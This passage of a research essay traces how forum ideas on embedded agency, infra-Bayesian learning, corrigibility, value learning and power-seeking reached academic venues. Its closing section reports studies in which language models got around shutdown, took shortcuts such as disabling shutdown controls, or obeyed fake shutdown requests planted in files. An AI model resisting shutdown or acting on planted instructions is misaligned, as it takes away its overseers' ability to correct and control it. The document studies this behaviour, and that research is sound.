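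They also gave a reason to expect the link. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent's program. A universe with two unrelated agents of that size needs about 2,000 bits for their programs, but one with two copies needs little more than 1,000. A prior that favours short descriptions will therefore strongly favour the universe with copies. The paper proves that a universal simplicity prior always produces some link of this kind. However, the agent may learn more slowly when the others are unlike it.

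### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium assumes that the others' moves stay fixed when one player considers a different move. Meulemans and colleagues dropped this assumption and defined two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent plays its best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how the others' choices correlate with its own, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's behaviour is also optimal given how similar the agents really are. The paper proves that embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In repeated games, they also approach an embedded equilibrium under additional conditions.

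The difference between the two matters for cooperation. An agent that has settled on cooperating never finds out what would have happened if it had defected, so it can't check its belief that its partner would have defected too. The agent in the five-and-ten problem is in much the same position. The theory requires the agent to give every possible history a positive probability, so that the best response is well defined. Including one completely random universe among its hypotheses is enough to meet this requirement. Demski and Garrabrant had warned that remedies of this sort stop an agent from dividing by zero but don't guarantee that its expectations about untried actions will be sensible.

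The agents also need a grain of truth about universes that contain them. Meulemans and colleagues extended reflective oracles to provide it, then proved that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult. They argued that their agents resemble current AI agents built on language models, which also predict a sequence of actions and observations. But a language model has no such guarantee about its predictions, and the ideal agents need far more computing power than any machine could have.

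The paper cites Demski and Garrabrant as the source of its shift to embedded agency but adopts only part of their programme. Its agents still have clearly defined actions and percepts, and they aren't smaller than their world or made of parts that could work against each other. A footnote sets functional decision theory aside as too hard to formalise in this setting.

The paper shows that senior researchers at a major company found the idea useful once it helped with a problem they already had. It doesn't show how conference reviewers would judge the idea, because it came out as a preprint of nearly 200 pages. Research on the paper's main tool has continued, most recently in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the November 2026 paper that also draws on logical induction.

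### The big world hypothesis

Other reinforcement learning researchers have concentrated on the fact that an agent is smaller than its world, which Google's theory leaves out. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this the big world hypothesis in 2024. An agent that can't store the best solution for its whole world should keep adjusting an approximate solution to its current situation. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) further concludes that a long-lived agent should help manage its own use of computing power, because designers can't foresee how its design will need to change.

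Earlier experiments imposed the limit directly, for example by restricting an agent's memory. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) obtained it by placing the agent inside its environment. One environment that meets their definition is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any program, including an agent that occupies a finite patch of cells and is therefore always smaller than the world around it.

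Lewandowski and colleagues gave the agent a goal called interactivity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple with or without the past, and so does an agent that acts at random, because the past doesn't help to predict it. A high score requires complex behaviour that the past makes predictable. They proved that an agent's size limits its score. They also proved that, for a version of interactivity that an agent can estimate, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

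They then tested neural networks that observed only their own actions. Networks with the usual nonlinear units failed to sustain their interactivity, while purely linear networks did sustain it, and deeper ones scored higher. It is less clear whether interactivity measures anything valuable, and the paper calls that claim speculative and philosophical.

Lewandowski and colleagues cite Demski and Garrabrant to support the claim that most theories leave out embeddedness. They take their motivation from Javed and Sutton, and trace the idea of continual adaptation to work from 1994, 1998 and 2007, which predates LessWrong. Mark Ring, who wrote the 1994 work, also co-wrote a 2012 paper on agents embedded in space and time, which Demski and Garrabrant cite. The big world hypothesis therefore seems to have grown mainly out of academic research, and the 2025 paper connected it to the forum's version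 of embedded agency. Unlike the 2018 series, the paper gave reviewers theorems, an algorithm and experiments to assess.

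## Infra-Bayesianism and the learning theory conferences

Vanessa Kosoy also began with an agent that is smaller than its world, and asked what guarantees it could still have. She worked as a software engineer for more than 15 years before turning to alignment, and was a research associate at MIRI when Daniel Filan interviewed her for the podcast AXRP (2021). She wrote the Optimal Predictors draft covered in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review. In July 2018 she posted a research agenda that based alignment on learning theory, the mathematics of how reliably and how fast a program can learn. From 2020 she and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism within that agenda in a long series of forum posts. Five years later, parts of it appeared in a leading machine learning journal and at COLT.

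Most guarantees in learning theory assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that the physical world involves far more computation than any agent inside it can perform. Other agents add to the difficulty through the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider that problem still open in general, despite progress with reflective oracles.

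Agnostic learning is a standard fallback in learning theory. The learner assumes nothing about the world and tries to do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class, but in reinforcement learning this usually takes an impractical amount of data.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy's alternative is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips, but whether they take the road to the beach or the road to the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis can give the average number of trips and leave open how the trips are split between the two roads.

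Many probability distributions fit such a hypothesis, and together they form a credal set, meaning a set of distributions that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then takes the action for which that value is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences in 1989, long before the forums existed.

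Suppose the program can choose between two settings. One favours the beach road, so drivers to the beach wait 10 seconds on average and drivers to the cinema wait 50. The other treats both roads alike, and everyone waits 25 seconds.

| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema | 80% go to the beach | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the beach road | 10 s | 50 s | 18 s | 50 s |
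| Treat both alike | 25 s | 25 s | 25 s | 25 s |

A Bayesian who expects 80% of drivers to go to the beach favours the beach road. An agent that makes no assumption about how drivers will split treats both roads alike, because favouring the beach road could mean a 50-second delay on a wet day. The Bayesian's choice does better if more than 62.5% of drivers go to the beach and worse if fewer do.

### Plans, and worlds that predict the agent

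The rule causes problems when an agent acts more than once, as a variant of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and pays the agent $1 if it is yellow. Otherwise the agent bets on red or blue, and wins $1 if the bet is correct.

Before the draw, the plan to bet on blue has exactly a 60/90 chance of winning, since it pays out on both blue and yellow. The plan to bet on red could have as little as a 30/90 chance, if there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue. Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates every distribution in its set and again considers the worst case, the chance of blue could be zero, while the chance of red is at least a third. It switches to red and abandons a plan it had good reason to make.

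Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping two more numbers for each distribution. One is the probability the distribution gave to what the agent saw, and the other is the reward the agent would have expected from the cases that did not happen. An urn with few blue balls has many yellow ones, which would have paid out, so the two effects cancel and the agent still bets on blue. Dai's updateless agent also keeps to the plan that looked best at the start. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa presented an implementation of his theory as a natural consequence of theirs.

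The forum posts handled worlds that predict the agent with a device called the Nirvana trick. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent's credal set includes a world for each possible prediction. If the agent's act contradicts the prediction, the hypothesis assigns it infinite reward, so a world where the prediction was wrong is never the worst case. The worst case is then $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and the agent takes one box because its worst case is better. This reproduces FDT's answer without requiring the agent to suppose that a calculation came out differently.

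### Regret against a guarantee

Learning theorists judge a learner by its regret, which usually means the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned in hindsight. Kosoy uses a weaker standard. Let V* be the best worst-case reward per round that an agent could secure if it knew the true hypothesis but not how the world would fill in the open parts. The regret over T rounds is then

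T × V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

In the traffic light example, treating both roads alike guarantees an average wait of 25 seconds, or 2,500 seconds per driver over 100 days. A program that causes 2,700 seconds of waiting over the same period has a regret of 200 seconds. If regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of days, it reaches 2,000 seconds after 10,000 days, and the average regret per day falls from 2 seconds to 0.2.

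Hindsight is a poor standard here because the model does not determine what would have happened under a different action. An impossibility result also shows that in some multi-step problems of this kind, any learner's regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner must achieve low regret under each of them, so a worst-case standard need not make it too timid. If 80% of drivers do go to the beach on average, and one of the learner's hypotheses includes this, the learner must bring the average wait down towards 18 seconds. The pessimism applies only to what none of its true hypotheses specifies.

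### From the forum to COLT

The first published version was Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem dated May 2024. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", and learns only from the results of its choices. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received a version in November 2024 and published it in July 2025. Appel and Kosoy presented their paper at COLT, held from 30 June to 4 July 2025. COLT accepted another of Kosoy's papers, "Ambiguous Online Learning", in 2026.

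The thesis replaced the name "infra-Bayesian" with "imprecise", and the COLT paper used "robust". Kosoy explained in *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, the forum post announcing the thesis, that she had chosen "imprecise" because the guarantee holds for the worst hypothesis in the class, so nothing about it is Bayesian in an interesting sense. She had also left out the forum posts' more general objects, which carry the extra numbers used in updating, because they would have needed too much explanation. The thesis and the papers use plain credal sets, which specialists in imprecise probability already knew.

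The safety motivation also became less prominent. None of the examples in either paper mentions aligning an advanced AI. The journal article uses traffic lights and a patient with an unpredictable symptom, and the COLT paper uses a household robot, a self-driving car and an investment portfolio.

The papers also offered reviewers much more. The journal article includes a standard problem, the stochastic linear bandit, as a special case. It proves that regret grows roughly as √T for hypotheses made of linear equations about average outcomes, such as "the trips add up to 1,000 on average". The result does not cover inequalities such as "at least 800 people go to the beach", and simple problems built from inequalities often have poor bounds. Kosoy considered this discovery surprising because ordinary learning theory has no counterpart to it.

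### A prediction market with a time limit

Appel and Kosoy extended a theory by Dylan Foster and colleagues that measures how hard a decision problem is to learn. The measure is based on how much regret a learner must risk among hypotheses it can't yet tell apart from its data. In the robust version, a hypothesis remains a candidate if it could have produced roughly what the learner expects to see. The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine, for many classes of hypotheses, whether regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

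The learner forms its expectations using a prediction market. Every hypothesis has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit reliably and eventually hold more than the total, which is impossible. The odds must therefore come to agree with every true hypothesis.

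The market's predictions can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis is that some arm yields a reward of at least 0.7, the arm actually yields 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. To correct this, Appel and Kosoy added a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

The announcement, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, describes this as a tight connection to logical induction, which uses a market in the same way. Unlike logical induction, this market has a bound on its total error. With 1,000 hypotheses, the error, measured by a standard distance between distributions, stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. Such a bound is possible because the list of hypotheses is finite and every bet settles immediately, whereas a bet on a mathematical statement may never settle. MIRI's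 market idea reached a learning theory conference as part of a proof about regret.

The paper's main application is to reinforcement learning. An agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. At each step an adversary picks the reward and the next state from a set of permitted distributions, and may take the whole history into account. Rewards are scaled so that, for at least one permitted way of behaving, the expected reward still to come never exceeds 1. Appel and Kosoy proved that some learner has regret of at most about

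H × √(S³ × A × T),

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The previous best bound, from Yi Tian and colleagues, grew as T to the power 2/3, while the new one grows as √T. After a million episodes, these factors are 10,000 and 1,000. Tian and colleagues were studying games against an unknown opponent and did not describe their work as robust learning. The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, S, so with rewards on the same scale it becomes the smaller of the two only after about S⁷ × A episodes, where A is the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 20 million episodes. The paper also gives no efficient algorithm.

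### Which versions a computer can solve

In a later note on the thesis, Kosoy wrote that robust linear bandits still lacked an efficient algorithm, probably because nobody had got around to finding one. Her October 2026 paper with Vinayak Pathak partly confirms this by giving a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T, the best possible rate. The result requires the arms and the outcomes each to form a ball, the reward to be linear, and each hypothesis to consist of linear equations whose solution set is never nearly tangent to the outcome ball.

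The learner starts by assuming that the adversary has very few options, which makes every arm look better than it is. It plays the arm with the best apparent guarantee many times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the range those options allow, it enlarges the set of options. This can happen only a few times, because each enlargement expands the set substantially. Kosoy and Pathak's first version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T. The improved version stops playing an arm as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough.

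Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. The solved case also doesn't cover the traffic example, because its settings and traffic levels form boxes instead of balls. Even if the learner could instantly find the best arm for any known hypothesis, some problems would remain hard to learn.

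Unlike the two 2025 papers, this one opens with the danger of a misaligned superintelligence. Kosoy and Pathak describe their result as a small step towards the efficient learners Kosoy called for in her 2018 agenda.

### Complaints from readers

Forum readers found the original posts hard to follow. In January 2021 Adam Shimi called the sequence "really dense" and compared its approach to a textbook's. Appel acknowledged remarks that it was a formidable body of work. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) offered problems for readers who wanted to learn to write their own proofs. Appel and Kosoy have since added a note to the opening post advising newcomers to start instead with Brittany Gelb's later introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, because the post's notation is obsolete.

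The conference paper is in one respect a better introduction than the posts, because it assumes no knowledge of either infra-Bayesianism or logical induction. A reader of the announcement who asked for a simpler explanation was told to read the paper, whose first 13 pages explain all the results. Because the paper was written for outside reviewers, it had to include the explanation that forum readers had been asking for.

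Others doubted that the theory was useful. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* noticed that its examples were all puzzles from decision theory, and asked whether the approach ever led to better beliefs or only to better choices in such puzzles. The main advantage, according to the reply, was realizability. That answers the question in principle, but the published work contains theorems and no trained system. Kosoy describes the linear bandit as a toy model for testing whether infra-Bayesian learning would need impossible amounts of data. She leaves open whether algorithms of this kind will have a place in a final theory. She argues more broadly that real agents will at best approximate the theory, as they do ordinary Bayesianism, but that knowing the ideal should still help people understand them.

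### Who paid, and who lent their name

Most of the funding came from non-university sources. MIRI, the Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the Survival and Flourishing Corporation and the British government's research agency ARIA supported the COLT paper. ARIA and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supported the 2026 work. Kosoy's papers also list an affiliation with the mathematics department of the Technion in Haifa.

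The closest thing to an academic sponsor was Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a prominent learning theorist at the Hebrew University who supervised the thesis. His supervision may have helped Kosoy present the work in terms that learning theorists recognise, which is one way a sponsor can help. But he did not co-author any of the later papers. The journal article has a single author, and the COLT paper had no professor among its authors.

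This favours poor fit over the lack of a champion as the explanation. The same two people who wrote the forum posts got through review at COLT after restating part of their theory as a problem about regret. They had also proved new theorems by then, so the change of presentation doesn't fully explain the acceptance. Reviewers accepted the part closest to existing learning theory, while the treatment of predictors and updateless choice stayed mainly on the forum.

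Senior theorists have meanwhile arrived at a similar idea. In February 2026, Shai Ben-David, who wrote a standard textbook with Shalev-Shwartz, published a study with Alireza Pour and Farnam Mansouri. It examines learners whose hypotheses allow several correct answers to each question. Kosoy and Pathak consider it close in spirit to their own work.

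## Corrigibility, value learning and power-seeking: problems that did find academic supporters

Kosoy got parts of infra-Bayesianism into learning theory venues by restating them as claims about regret. Three other problems from the same circle of writers gained more academic support, with papers at NeurIPS or the general AI conference IJCAI that had professors among their authors. Corrigibility is about AI systems that don't resist correction, and value learning is about systems that work out what people want. Power-seeking is the tendency of agents with very different goals to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

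### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

In *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2010), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered guarding against a hostile AI by placing someone nearby with a detonator. He pointed out that the AI would then have a reason to seize the detonator or control the person holding it. He proposed removing that reason by making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator was used.

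Five years later he and three MIRI researchers worked the idea out in a small model in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper sets five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button: it should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent the press, not try to cause the press, make sure any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal job.

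An obvious design gives the agent one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down, and switches to the second when someone presses a shutdown button. But if the agent expects a utility of 10 from working and 3 from shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming.

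Utility indifference adds a correction to the shutdown score. If a is the agent's first action, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a],

where E stands for the expected value. In the first example f is 7, so both cases are worth 10 and the agent will pay nothing to change the odds of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, f is a fixed number that no later action can change, so the agent still does whatever U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

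The correction also removes incentives the designers wanted to keep. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take an extra minute. If the agent skips this step, a shutdown would leave the machines running, which is a disaster under U_S. But f rises by exactly as much as U_S falls, so the agent skips the step to save the minute.

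A second failure involves a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The formula therefore assigns a value of 10 whether or not the button is pressed, and the agent builds the arm. It acts as if pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. Soares and colleagues compared this to the "managing the news" that critics attribute to evidential decision theory. They thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix it, but how to reason counterfactually was another of MIRI's unsolved problems.

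They concluded that the problem was still "wide-open". According to MIRI, the paper went to a workshop on AI and ethics at the AAAI conference. Koen Holtman later made progress outside any university group. His *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a safety layer for utility maximisers and proves, within a detailed model, that the layer counteracts their incentive to resist changes.

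### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook, took up the shutdown problem with his colleagues Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel and the graduate student Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Their 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, describes its model as similar in spirit to the one in "Corrigibility", but changes what the agent knows. The robot wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is.

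The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can shut itself down, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human about the plan and wait, leaving the switch working.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows the plan's true value will allow it when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

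The benefit comes entirely from the information in the human's choice. If presses were random and came half the time, waiting would be worth only 2. Human mistakes also reduce the value of waiting, but by less. The table compares the robot above with one that is 95% sure its plan is good.

| How often the human chooses wrongly | Value of waiting, 60% sure (acting is worth 4) | Value of waiting, 95% sure (acting is worth 9.25) |
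|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 9.5 |
| 2% of the time | 5.84 | 9.31 |
| 10% of the time | 5.2 | 8.53 |
| 30% of the time | 3.6 | 6.58 |

The unsure robot waits for the human's decision unless the human errs more than a quarter of the time. The confident one stops waiting once the error rate passes about 2.6%, and a robot that was certain would bypass a human who ever made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A designer can't solve the problem of robots bypassing humans by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too unsure to be useful. The researchers also noted that a robot with another way to learn the human's wishes might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

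Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about goals and thought it unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent is unsure what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists when the alarmed programmers try to turn it off. It is uncertain about the facts but not about the programmers' mistaken definition. The off-switch game avoids this case by assuming that the robot's goal is the human's own utility, and it also leaves out successor agents. IJCAI published the off-switch paper in 2017. Russell's group had made corrigibility a publishable problem partly by setting aside some of its hardest requirements.

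Others could then vary the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it using the economist John Harsanyi's standard method for games in which players are unsure of the payoffs. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau instead treated shutdown as an interruption during training and found conditions under which it doesn't distort what an agent learns. They published that work at UAI in 2016.

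### Value learning as a game for two players

Value learning was on MIRI's 2014 list of topics. In *Motivated Value Selection*, presented at the same AAAI workshop, Armstrong (2015) described one of the difficulties with value learning, which is that an agent's existing values may affect how willingly it learns new ones and may lead it to manipulate the learning process.

Russell had been working on a related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, since 1998. It infers what someone wants from what they do, assuming that they act as well as possible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two faults in using it for alignment. The first is that a robot that copied its owner's goals would want coffee for itself in the morning, which is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the owner's reward instead. The second is that behaving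 efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot. For example, someone who silently makes a cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the rule that determines it. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming in either goal.

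In one example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If only her own output counted, she should make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects people to do this will conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Under the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between about 0.45 and 0.55.

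Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed how to solve the game. In general, planning for two players who hold private information is extremely hard. Here only the human has any, and it never changes, so they could convert the game into a planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything. With 100 states of the world and 20 possible preferences, that problem has 2,000 hidden states. They tested an approximate algorithm for teaching on a simulated robot that had to find its way around a grid. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones designed to earn the most reward.

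NeurIPS published the paper in 2016. Solving the game it defined still took a lot of computation, which gave students something definite to improve. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) solved the game using models of human thinking from cognitive science. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is rational.

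### Why most goals favour staying on

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with almost any goal would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Critics including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker thought such fears came from assuming that machines would have human drives.

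Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University who posted on the forums, set out to prove a precise version of the claim. His co-authors included Prasad Tadepalli, a professor there, and Andrew Critch, who had published the robust cooperation result for bounded programs. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) covers finite worlds in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each.

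They defined the power of a state as the best reward an agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose every final state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one of them gets 1/2 on average, one that can choose the better of two gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three gets 3/4.

The proof depends on symmetry. Suppose a robot can end up switched off or in one of three rooms, and these outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to it in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and staying on is best in 18 of them. The count is the same for any four different values, so for any such reward function, most rearrangements of its values make it optimal to stay on. Turner and colleagues proved this for agents that maximise average reward over time, in any world where one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. In Pac-Man,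 for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state and surviving leaves thousands of possible outcomes, so most reward functions favour surviving.

NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021, although it relied on proofs and small worked examples instead of trained agents. So a lack of experiments was not enough to keep a forum topic out. Reviewers didn't need a new framework to judge this theorem because it used the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning and addressed a public argument between well-known researchers.

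### Optimal agents and trained ones

The main objection to the theorem is that it is about optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, and said they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner later became one of the work's harshest critics. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, he already doubted that maximising an objective was the right way to think about safe AI. In May 2023 he added a note to his forum post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

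*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli published at NeurIPS in 2022, dropped the assumption of optimality. It showed that similar tendencies appear in any decision procedure that can be redirected towards many different outcomes by changing its settings. Turner wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that this version has a chance of applying to realistic agents.

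That still leaves the question of which settings training will produce. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed in 2023 that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and concluded that it would probably avoid shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad rejects this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it never saw an albino snake in training. This is a strong objection, because counting reward functions shows only what most possible goals would favour, while developers don't pick goals at random and models generalise from what they have learned.

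Philosophers have also worked on the shutdown problem. In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful, much as in the off-switch game. Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between futures of different lengths, and a group led by Carissa Cullen has trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds.

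Thorstad objects that Cullen's agent gives up reward. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short episode or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long one, while Cullen's chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. But an agent that preferred the long episode would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to cut it short, and removing that reason requires some loss of this kind.

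### Do language models resist shutdown?

Researchers can now test these ideas on working systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

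Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setup, counting anything but immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 7% of the time at first and 84% of the time after an advance warning. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 trials, even after learning that a newer model would replace it. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions explained the results better than a survival drive. A commenter replied that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning just as Omohundro predicted, and that explicit instructions merely outweigh that reasoning for now. The two sides largely agree on what the models did but disagree about whether the same reasoning will grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

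Newer tests use more ordinary tasks. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

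Thornley co-wrote another test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026). It inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and asked seven models to respond, 63,000 times in all. The models could confirm that a request was genuine by checking a digital signature. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark, and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.1%.

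Without the signature system, Qwen's rate on that benchmark rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. But some of that caution is useful. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. In the off-switch game, too, an agent has less reason to defer when a request is a poor guide to what its owner wants.

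Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then asked for a delay because its finished work was "complete and unsubmitted". Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives don't establish its real motive. Most of the failures consisted of further work on the task, and they look more like reluctance to abandon it than a general wish to survive.

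### Had the supporters picked the easy problems?

| Problem | Academic supporters | Change of formulation | Venue | Next steps for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Russell, Dragan and Abbeel | From designing a utility function to a game in which the human's choice carries information | IJCAI, 2017 | Vary the human's errors and what the robot knows |
| Value learning | Russell, Dragan and Abbeel | From inferring goals by watching to a game with a shared reward | NeurIPS, 2016 | Find faster algorithms and better models of how people teach |
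| Power-seeking | Tadepalli | From a claim about intelligent agents to a theorem about optimal policies | NeurIPS, 2021 | Extend the theorem to agents that aren't optimal |

Dewey later cited the contrast between problems like corrigibility, value learning and power-seeking and MIRI's core agenda as a reason to doubt that agenda. But the two sets of problems differed before any professor became involved. Soares said that MIRI looked for questions that didn't suit the established methods of computer science, whereas these three suited them at least in part.

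Value learning is the clearest case of a forum problem that found academic supporters. Russell had introduced the basic technique a decade before LessWrong existed, and in 2004 Abbeel built on it with a method for learning tasks from demonstrations. In 2014 Tadepalli co-wrote a model of an assistant that doesn't know its user's goal. All three were extending their own work to a question they had come to think important. The argument about power-seeking remained informal for years, but Turner, then a student, brought the topic from the forums and needed only standard mathematics to formalize it.

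Corrigibility fits this explanation less well. Soares and colleagues had tried and failed to solve it, and nothing in their paper suggested that it would soon be tractable. Russell's group found a tractable version because they knew the literature on inferring goals and were willing to change the question. A sponsor can give that kind of help, which makes the lack of one a more plausible explanation for the problems that stalled. But Russell's group succeeded by selecting the part of the problem that existing tools could handle. The original requirements, including the one about successor agents, are still a research target. Nayebi (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, restated all five that January at another AAAI workshop.

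## Does the lack of advocates count against the ideas?

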